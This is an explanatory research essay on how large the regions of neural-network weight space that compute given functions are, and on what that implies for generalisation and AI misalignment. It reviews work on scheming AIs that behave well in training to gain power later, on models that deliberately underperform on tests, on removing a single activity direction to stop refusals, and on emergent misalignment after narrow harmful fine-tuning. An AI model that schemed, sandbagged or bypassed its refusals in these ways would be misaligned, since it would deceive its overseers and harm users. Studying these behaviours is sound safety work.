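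Training usually starts from random weights, so a function's fraction is the chance that these initial weights compute it. Robustness is the share of small random changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. Connection and distance mean the same as they do for other systems with adjustable numbers.

The studies below measure functions and behaviours, such as how many images a network labels correctly, rather than an AI's values. Two AIs with different values could get the same score on a test, so the share of weights that reach a given score is not the share that give an AI good values.

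### Random weights compute simple functions

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a network small enough that they could identify every function it computed. The network has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 ReLU units, and one output of 0 or 1, with about 2,000 weights in total. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38), and the network can compute almost all of them.

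In a sample of 10^10 networks with random weights, some functions appeared many times. If all the functions were equally likely, each would be a target of 128 bits, and a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), which makes the most common function a target of only about 6.5 bits and, if the curve holds that far, the rarest a target of about 134 bits. The sample included only the more common functions, so the estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude comes from extending the curve to functions that no feasible sample would contain.

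The functions that random weights produced most often had short descriptions, as the simplicity bound of Dingle and colleagues predicts, and changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues also argue that once a network can compute nearly every function, adding more weights should hardly change the probability of each one. Similarly, lengthening a sequence with positions that don't affect the phenotype leaves the fraction of sequences that produce that phenotype unchanged.

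The bound shows which outputs a map favours if it is biased, but not whether it is biased. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that the simplest network, the perceptron, is biased. A perceptron has one weight for each input and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. Suppose there are two inputs and the weights have sizes 2 and 1. The table shows the sum for each pair of input values under every combination of weight signs.

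| Weights | Input 00 | Input 01 | Input 10 | Input 11 | Inputs that give a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 and 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Each combination of signs is equally likely, so each count in the last column has probability 1/4. The same holds for any number of inputs n, where every count from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^−n. With seven inputs, the one function that never outputs a 1 has probability 1/128, making it a target of 7 bits. A perceptron can compute seven functions that output a 1 for exactly one input pattern, and these have an average probability of 1/896, or 9.8 bits. Many more functions output a 1 for about half of the input patterns, and all those with the same count have a total probability of 1/128.

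This is a bias towards lopsided functions, which tend to be simple. It is not quite the same as a bias towards simplicity, because functions that copy one input are also simple, but they output 1 half the time and are considerably rarer than the constant function. The 2019 paper also proves that adding ReLU layers to very wide networks strengthens the bias.

### Does volume explain what networks learn?

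Large networks often have far more weights than training examples, so they can fit the examples perfectly with many different functions. If the seven-input network learns the right output for 64 of the 128 input combinations, 2^64 functions still fit, and most of them are wrong on about half of the other 64. Trained networks still tend to generalise, meaning they also do well on new examples.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the simplicity bias to test whether it is responsible for generalization. They used units with a different fixed function, tanh, for which the bias weakens as the random starting weights get larger. They compared a network whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 with one where it was 8, training both on 64 input combinations until neither made an error. The network with the larger starting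 weights, and so the weaker bias, did significantly worse on the other 64 when the correct function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

Under the weaker bias, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This makes them targets of roughly 45 bits, compared with 6 or 7 bits under the stronger bias. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The stronger bias almost exactly cancels this growth, so simple and complex functions are about equally common overall. Under the weaker bias, complex functions are much more common than simple ones, and training usually produces a function that is too complicated. The network's design was the same in both cases, so the size of a target also depends on the starting distribution.

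This account assumes that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume, meaning their share of the weights that fit the examples. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on a few examples, and it could favour some functions for reasons unrelated to volume. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested the assumption by training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counting how often each function appeared. According to the 2023 paper, these frequencies closely matched those from random sampling, to a first approximation.

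Other researchers have tested the assumption with guess and check, which draws weights at random until a network gets every training example right. If volume explains generalisation, these networks should generalise about as well as trained ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two recent tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that networks produced by guess and check generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes with a method from physics and found that, usually, most of the weight settings that fit the training data generalised at least as well as those found by SGD.

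The first test used at most 32 examples with two possible labels, and the second used much more data. Guess and check is impractical for large training sets. A network that labelled at random would fit all 32 examples once in 4 billion tries, but it would fit 600 images in ten categories only once in 10^600 tries. To study cases in between, Pakman and colleagues trained networks on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Each network had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, all either +1 or −1.

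They measured volumes with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk is biased towards combinations with low estimates, and each visit raises a combination's estimate. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative volumes. The advantage of SGD over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which may explain why the earlier tests disagreed. But 600 images is still a very small training set by modern standards.

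Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check generalises worse as layers get wider and better as more layers are added. Their proof is for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. A function's volume is therefore useful evidence about whether training will find it, but the training method still needs to be studied.

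A small volume is less of an obstacle to learning than it seems, because each training example rules out many wrong functions. Guess and check tries about 2^b functions before it finds a target of b bits. Standard learning theory then implies that, with m training examples, the error rate ε on new examples is roughly at most

ε ≤ (0.69b + ln(1/δ)) / m

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With ε and δ both at 1%, a target of 100 bits needs about 7,400 examples, and one of 1,000 bits needs about 70,000. The second target is 2^900 times smaller but needs less than ten times as many examples. Guess and check would take impossibly long to find either, so some guided method has to do the searching. The bound also applies only to new examples of the same kind as the training data. It gives no assurance about a powerful AI in situations unlike any in its training.

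### Measuring the region around a trained network

Researchers can start from a modern network's trained weights and measure how far the surrounding region extends, since they can't find the network's function by drawing weights at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) applied this method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They counted a nearby setting of the weights as the same network if its predictions differed only slightly from the original's, by less than 0.01 nats on average. They estimated the chance of drawing such a setting from the distribution of initial weights at 1 in 10^360,000,000. Specifying a target that small takes about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight.

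The method picks a random direction from the trained weights and measures the distance r at which the network's predictions have changed by more than a set limit. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. This average is very hard to estimate because the exponent is so large. With only 1,000 weights, a direction in which the region extends 10% further counts 1.1^1000, or about 10^41, times as much. A few long directions therefore contain nearly all the volume, and random samples almost always miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling more often in directions where the predictions seemed to change slowly, then correcting for the extra sampling. This raised their estimates considerably, but the estimates are probably still too low, and the researchers say it is unclear how close they are to the true volume.

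The estimate also leaves out settings elsewhere in the space that compute the same function. Some of these differ only in the order of units within a layer. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in about 10^2,568 ways, but counting every ordering of a hundred such layers would remove only about 257,000 of the 360 million zeros. Nobody knows how much volume the other equivalent settings contain.

The phenotype is also defined very narrowly, because a network whose predictions match Pythia 31M's to within 0.01 nats is almost a copy of it. Many different networks might be equally good language models, and together they would form a larger target.

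Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with many equivalent settings, describes how quickly a region shrinks as its definition gets stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of the nearby settings whose error exceeds the minimum by at most c. For small c,

V(c) ~ c^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time c is halved, the target grows by λ bits. Suppose a network has two weights, and its error is the sum of their squares. The settings with an error of at most c form a disc of area πc, so λ is 1, and halving c adds one bit. If the error depends on only one of the weights, the disc becomes a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of c. Then λ is 1/2, and halving c adds only half a bit. The coefficient is thus a measure of how much precision costs, and says little about how large the region was to begin with.

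If every direction in a network of n weights raises the error in this way, λ is n/2. Scherlis and Belrose report that coefficients measured on training error always fall below this maximum, but their own measure, based on changes in predictions, came close to it. For Pythia 31M, allowing ten times as much change in predictions would therefore multiply the volume by about 10^15,000,000, still leaving some 345 million of the 360 million zeros.

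Scherlis and Belrose also found that the region shrinks as training continues. They compared an image classifier trained in the ordinary way with one that was also rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of images. The second network still did well on its ordinary training images but generalised worse, and it ended up in a smaller region. This fits the view that simple functions which generalise well have more volume, although the second network had the larger region for much of its training. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of this view, that training is equivalent to sampling in proportion to volume, is probably false.

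### Paths between separately trained networks

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output doesn't change. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 40 units has 40! orders, or about 8 × 10^47. The seven-input network has two such layers, so any setting in which all the units differ has about 7 × 10^95 rearranged copies.

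The straight line between two such copies often leaves the region. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number x by adding the outputs of two ReLU units, one with incoming weight +1 and the other with −1. In the rearranged copy, the first unit has −1 and the second +1. Halfway between the two copies, both weights are 0, and the network outputs 0 for every x. A curved path between them also leaves the region, because each incoming weight has to pass through 0 to change sign, and when it does, the network fails for either positive or negative numbers.

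A third unit with an outgoing weight of 0 makes an exact path possible:

1. Set the spare unit's incoming weight to +1. This has no effect on the output.
2. Gradually lower the first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 0 while raising the spare unit's from 0 to 1. Their combined output stays the same.
3. Change the first unit's incoming weight to −1, which now has no effect, and transfer the second unit's work to it in the same way.
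4. Change the second unit's incoming weight to +1 and transfer the spare unit's work to it.

The first two units have now changed places, and the network computed the absolute value correctly throughout. Spare genes connected separate neutral networks in toyLIFE for a similar reason. Large neural networks usually have spare capacity, which may partly explain why their good regions are connected. However, real networks seldom have units that do nothing.

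Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, 2018) and Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, 2018) found such connections in practice between image classifiers trained from different random starts. The error rose sharply along the straight line between the weights of two networks, but it stayed low along certain curved paths. A path with a single bend was often enough. In *Git Re-Basin* (2023), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa showed that permutation symmetry causes much of the barrier on the straight line. When they reordered the units of one network to match those of another, the barrier almost disappeared for some sufficiently wide networks.

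The networks along a low-error path may handle new examples differently. They share a coarse phenotype, low error, but not necessarily a finer one, such as the exact function they compute.

Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start close together, which makes straight low-error paths between them more likely but does not guarantee them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained copies of one pretrained language model to classify text. The copies fell into clusters. Error stayed low along straight lines between copies in the same cluster, but rose along lines between clusters. Copies in different clusters tended to generalise in different ways.

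### What pretraining changes

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a very large amount of text, then adapt it to particular tasks. For adaptation, the relevant starting distribution is the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights. A target can occupy a very different fraction of this neighbourhood than of the random starting distribution.

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) measured such fractions by adding small random changes to every weight of a pretrained model. It defined solution density as the share of changes that raise the model's score on a task by at least a chosen margin. The table gives the share that at least matched the original score, for the smallest and largest models tested.

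| Task | 0.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 64% (0.6 bits) |
| Combining given numbers to reach a total (Countdown) | 8% (3.6 bits) | 60% (0.7 bits) |

Many of these changes improved the score. Gan and Isola tried up to 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 that did best on 200 examples, and combined the answers of the 50 resulting networks by vote. This matched or outperformed standard training methods in most of their tests. With the same method, networks without pretraining still scored near zero. Gan and Isola call the neighbourhood of a large pretrained model a thicket because good solutions are so dense there.

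A small experiment suggests why pretraining has this effect. Small changes were made to the weights of a simple network to find ones that made it continue a particular straight line. Without pretraining, these changes had almost no effect on the output. After pretraining to continue many kinds of curve, different changes gave different plausible continuations, some of them close to the line. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly.

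The 64% is not directly comparable with the 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M, because doing at least as well as before on one test is a much looser requirement than making almost the same predictions as a particular network. Pretraining also changes the map. The rule that turns a small change in the weights into a function now includes the pretrained weights, which contain a great deal of information about language and mathematics. This rule is therefore not simple in the sense that the bound on complex outputs requires, so a function with a long description can occupy a large share of the neighbourhood.

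It is less clear how much of the improvement reflects better reasoning. For a model with 3 billion weights, Gan and Isola found that corrections to the format of answers added 19 percentage points to the score on the school mathematics problems, while newly solved problems added 12. They also found that most changes improved some tasks and harmed others, so a target that requires several improvements at once is smaller. If 60% of changes were good enough for each of seven tasks and the tasks were independent, only about 3% would be good enough for all of them.

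Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the improvements but disputed the explanation in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They left the weights unchanged and instead gave each copy of the model a fixed, random preference for some words over others. Selecting the best copies and combining their answers by vote raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing the weights, with the same number of tries, raised it to 74.7%. In a broader comparison, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

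Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting can produce the improvements without a dense region of experts, though they accept that the neighbourhood may still have useful structure. Their conclusion makes the measured densities less impressive, because many of the changes may alter which words the model prefers without altering how it reasons. It does not overturn those densities, which came from scoring each changed model by itself.

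Developers can adapt a pretrained model by training very few numbers, which is better evidence that pretraining shrinks the remaining task. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by learning one list of numbers for each layer and adding it to the layer's activity for every input. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same as with a standard method that trains about 200 times as many numbers. Gan and Isola cite a more extreme case, in which Morris and colleagues (2026) taught a model to reason about mathematics by adjusting only 13 numbers, which contain at most 416 bits at 32 bits each.

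These describe the new behaviour relative to the pretrained model, so they can be short even if the behaviour is very complex, but only if the model can nearly do it already. Gröger and colleagues also taught models arbitrary rules, such as a cipher, that no pretraining could have supplied. They then kept only the part of the standard method's adjustment that was the same for every input. That part preserved 74% of the improvement for arbitrary rules, compared with 92% for simple operations that the model already knew, such as copying text.

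This evidence weakens the second premise of the small-target argument, that a long description implies a small share of the possibilities. Pretrained models are trained on a great deal of text about human values, so developers may not need to supply a full specification. But if the analogy with these tasks holds, further training would still have to supply a few hundred or a few thousand bits to select good values from everything else the model has learned to represent, including bad values. No experiment has measured how many bits that takes.

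### How far refusal survives changes to the weights

Perturbation studies come closest to measuring values when they test whether a model refuses harmful requests, which developers train it to do after pretraining. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of several open models in random directions and checked whether they still refused. Small changes made little difference, but beyond a certain distance refusal collapsed abruptly. They called the region where the models stayed safe a "safety basin".

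A basin that is wide in random directions may still be very narrow in a few others. A random change to 7 billion weights has, on average, only about 1/84,000 of its length in any one chosen direction (the square root of 7 billion is about 84,000). Random changes therefore almost never test the worst directions, but an attacker can look for them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a weakness in the internal activity of 13 open models, which mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but kept nearly all their other abilities when one pattern of activity was removed. Chaves and colleagues likewise objected to volume as a measure of robustness in the fly embryo, because a large region can still be narrow in some directions.

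Random changes to a network's weights can also expose a behaviour that training has hidden. Tice and colleagues (2025) added noise to the weights of models that deliberately did badly on certain tests, and some of the models then did better. In those models, the noise evidently disrupted the tendency to hide the ability but not the ability itself, so two behaviours in the same network can differ greatly in robustness. Gan and Isola doubt that this effect explains their own results, because random changes also improved a model whose public training records contain no sign of deliberate underperformance.

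Refusal is only a behaviour, and a model might refuse because it has good values, because it has learned which requests resemble those its developers penalised, or because refusing helps it avoid further training. The width of a safety basin measures how far the weights can change before the model stops refusing, whichever of these reasons it has.

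## What a good training score leaves undetermined

Models that refuse harmful requests for very different reasons can get the same training score. The weight settings that score equally well in training form an equal-loss set. If this set is large and connected, training can easily find a network that does well, but the set may also contain networks that behave very differently outside training.

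Biologists call the corresponding effect cryptic genetic variation. A mutation may have no effect until the environment changes or another mutation occurs. For example, many people who inherit a shortage of the enzyme G6PD have no symptoms until they eat fava beans or take certain malaria drugs, which can destroy their red blood cells.

The three-gene circuits that Payne and Wagner studied show how such differences stay hidden. Suppose a circuit must go from state 011 to state 000, and its table takes it there in one step. The circuit then does not use the table's entry for state 100. Two circuits can therefore both do the required job while differing by a single mutation in that entry, which leads to 000 in the first circuit and back to 100 in the second. If a new environment starts them at 100, they end in different states. If a further mutation makes 011 lead to 100, the first circuit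 still reaches 000, but the second stays at 100.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new kinds of input. They conclude that standard tests can't give enough assurance that a widely used, generally capable AI is safe, and that researchers need to understand how training data shapes a network's internal workings.

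*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many models to label strings of brackets as true or false, using a million examples. Half the strings were properly nested, such as `(())`, and were labelled true. The rest had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were labelled false. A model can get every example right by checking the nesting or just by counting the two kinds of bracket. The two rules disagree only on strings such as `)(`, which has equal numbers but is not nested. The study kept such strings out of training and used 1,000 of them to test how each model generalised.

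Accuracy on the training strings can't distinguish the two rules, and neither can accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds. The researchers could use the 1,000 test strings to tell the rules apart only because they already knew which two rules to compare. Developers of a general-purpose AI don't have a complete list of the rules it might have learned.

### Would the same counting predict overfitting?

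Some writers infer from the size of the equal-loss set that training will probably produce a bad network. Carlsmith made an argument of this kind in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, whereas almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to score well. High-scoring schemers therefore outnumber high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

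In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, fitting the training examples but failing on new ones. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every problem. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training problems right. Of those, only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 also gets more than half of the remaining problems right. By this count, the network should almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it generalised.

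Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. Similarly, the share of AIs with good goals is undefined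 until someone specifies how to sample the AIs.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a definite inner goal apart from its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about frogs that snap at flies. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that training only has to do the same for AI. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

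This reply depends on the environment staying the same, as the frog example shows. The two kinds of frog are equally successful as long as black dots are usually flies, but in a place full of drifting black seeds, one kind would eat and the other might starve. A very capable AI is likely to meet situations that its training did not include, partly because its own actions could create them.

### Networks trained to fail

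Networks can compute functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, so they don't generalise merely because they are unable to do otherwise. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment from Tom Goldstein's research group that shows this. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained "poisoned" networks by rewarding right answers on the training set and wrong answers on a second set of examples. They then measured accuracy on a third set not used in training. Scherlis and Belrose later measured the region of a similarly poisoned network.

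| Task | Ordinary network, new examples | Poisoned network, new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separating two classes of points in a spiral | 98.5% | below 53% (chance is 50%) |
| Recognising house numbers in photographs | 97.1% | 28.2% |

All of these networks scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on the ordinary training examples. For the spiral, Huang and colleagues also saved the ordinary network's weights at intervals during training and started a poisoned search from each saved set. Every search soon found a bad network nearby. These bad networks were close partly because the searches started from the saved weights, but the results show that ordinary training passed near many bad networks without ending up at one.

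They explain this by volume. For the house numbers, the low-error region around a good network had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the region around a bad one. The good region need not be much wider for this to be true, because in a network with 270,000 weights, a region only 9% wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume.

The experiment supports Belrose and Pope's claim that bad networks can be abundant without being a likely result of training. It is less reassuring about scheming, because a schemer would pass an ordinary test on new examples of the same kind as the training data, which the poisoned networks fail.

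Later work also shows that the largest region doesn't always contain the best network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) repeated the poisoning experiment on other images and again found that the poisoned networks usually had much smaller regions. It then compared networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of 60,000 handwritten digits, all of which fit the 1% sample. The network trained on the full set generalised far better than the one trained on the sample, but training on the sample never found it. Its region was much smaller than the other network's when measured by error on the sample alone.

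More data changed which network had the larger region. As Fan and colleagues added correctly labelled images, nearly all the regions shrank, but those around the worse networks shrank faster. A good network that is hard to find with little data can therefore become the likely result with more, provided the worse networks get the added examples wrong. In the bracket task, adding a million strings on which the two rules agree would not eliminate either rule.

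The network that training reaches also depends on the initial weights. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) reports a way to construct initial weights, without using the correct labels, from which ordinary training reaches a network that fits the data but generalises badly. Ordinary training from random initial weights seems to avoid such networks.

### What to count instead

Several people replied to Belrose and Pope that a sensible counting argument counts settings of the weights rather than functions. More settings produce a simple function than a complex one, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A short specification leaves most of a program's bits free, so many programs satisfy it.

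Byrnes thinks this corrected count still favours bad goals. His argument assumes an AI that can already deceive its developers. Such an AI could get a high training score with almost any goal, because pretending to be helpful would serve that goal. Training therefore can't favour helpfulness over the many other goals. Byrnes accepts that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to think an AI won't scheme.

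Another participant claimed more generally that human values get little weight under any reasonable measure. On this view, even after allowing for the biases of neural networks, most of the likely solutions that score well in training don't generalise as people want. A critic asked why the same claim doesn't rule out image recognition, or assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't include.

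The critic's main example was a video game in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in about 2% of training games was enough to correct this. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned the intended one. The correction worked because the researchers knew the AI had confused the coin with the right-hand end of the level, and they could build games in which the coin was somewhere else.

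In a similar exchange prompted by the May 2026 essay, one reader argued that only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings that make a huge network superintelligent would produce a friendly AI. The author replied that most DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution made legs common among intelligent animals. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to create a training process that makes "don't kill us" equally common. That seems right, and it counts against confident predictions of either success or failure.

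Carlsmith replied that counting is meant for cases where little else is known. Suppose we know only that a man ate dinner at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. If we then learn that he prefers golf to films, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we still know little about his taste in food. Similarly, the absence of overfitting is useful evidence about scheming only if whatever makes training avoid overfitting also makes it avoid schemers. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but a schemer's goal could be very simple. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this possibility, because scheming requires reasoning that honest behaviour does not.

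He also pointed out that two of his arguments take into account the path that training takes. In one, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training, then realises that it can protect this goal by scoring well. In the other, training moves an AI from its current goal to the nearest one that gets the highest score. So many different goals can motivate scheming that one of them may be close by. This argument depends on distance, which can be short even when the fraction is tiny.

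### Which solution training prefers

Since counting alone can't settle the matter, some researchers study which of several high-scoring solutions training actually finds. Singular learning theory offers a prediction based on each solution's error and its local learning coefficient λ, the rate at which the region around it shrinks as the permitted error falls. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the formula for Bayesian learning, an idealised method that weights every setting by its initial probability and its fit to the data. If solutions A and B have average errors L_A and L_B on n training examples, the odds of A over B are approximately

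ln(odds) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

When the errors are equal, the first term disappears and the solution with the lower λ is favoured. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2 in λ, the odds in its favour are about a million to one.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that Bayesian learning can favour a simple solution even if it has a higher error. Suppose solution A is a crude, misaligned version of the intended solution, B. If A's error is 0.001 higher but its λ is 10 lower, the formula favours A until there are about 117,000 training examples. A training set that specifies the right behaviour perfectly may therefore still produce the wrong one if it is too small. Real training isn't Bayesian learning, though, and that the two match is only a hypothesis with some support.

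Wang and Murfet tested the theory on the bracket task. They estimated how each training string affected the λ of the counting rule and of the nesting rule. They then retrained models with more or less weight on the strings that affected the two λs most differently, many of which were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of brackets. This changed the proportion of models that learned each rule, although both rules fit the training strings perfectly. Developers may therefore be able to influence which solution a network learns without adding examples that separate the candidates. They would first need an example of each solution to measure, which is easy to get for two bracket rules but much harder for good values and a convincing imitation of them.

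Chance events early in a model's history can also matter more than later training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment on seven models pretrained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. The researchers fine-tuned each model 14 times with different seeds, and the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. They had chosen the seven to cover the full range of outcomes, which raises this figure, but pretraining seeds also mattered more than fine-tuning seeds in a random sample of 43. Accuracy on examples like those used in fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.51 with generalisation, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variance.

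### Narrow and general misalignment

The most relevant experiments for values concern emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training on other narrow kinds of bad advice has the same effect. At least two solutions seem to fit such training data. The model could give bad advice only on the training topic, or it could become harmful in general.

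In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why training finds the general solution. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, and it became harmful in general. They then tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Adding good advice on other topics didn't work, because the model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When there were few enough bad examples to prevent this, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice. They succeeded by penalising changes in the model's answers on other topics.

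| Fine-tuning data | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other topics | below 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changes on other topics | up to 65% | 0% |

With both solutions available, Soligo and colleagues compared them in three ways, using adjustments to the model that ranged from a single list of numbers to a much larger set:

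- To measure efficiency, they scaled each adjustment up and down and recorded the error on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower error, usually with a smaller adjustment.
- To measure stability, they mixed random noise into each adjustment. The narrow solution's error rose faster at every level of noise.
- They also removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training. It went back to the general one.

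The two solutions therefore do not strictly belong to the same equal-loss set, because the general one scores better even on medical questions. In the post's discussion, one of its authors suggested that the narrow solution needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that occasional mistakes by this check add a lot to the error. The error on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the training answer. Suppose the general solution always gives that answer a probability of 0.5, for an average error of 0.69. If the narrow solution gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases but 0.001 when the check fails, its average error is 0.83, although its average probability is higher. A reader doubted that a language model would often fail to recognise a medical question, and the author presented the explanation as a conjecture.

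Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a model could imitate the data by learning the equivalent of that instruction. Limiting the misalignment to medical questions would require a slightly longer instruction. This fits a bias towards simple solutions, but the experiment may therefore overstate how readily other kinds of bad data produce general misalignment.

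Follow-up studies in 2026 partly support these results. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the training step size changed over time, hoping to reach other solutions. They found no run that was meaningfully better aligned in general at a similar or lower training error. In most of their comparisons, models became more misaligned as their training error fell. They can't tell whether the runs all reached the same solution or several solutions with the same fault.

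Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the general solution uses patterns of activity that a model has before the harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking an equal number of random patterns changed nothing. Adding the patterns to a model without any harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not separate the two solutions. All the measurements come from one model with 14 billion weights.

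If training tends to select whatever general pattern a model already represents efficiently, then a little training on good behaviour could activate a general pattern of good behaviour, which might help developers. Early results seemed to support this. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice until it was broadly misaligned, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

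Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.
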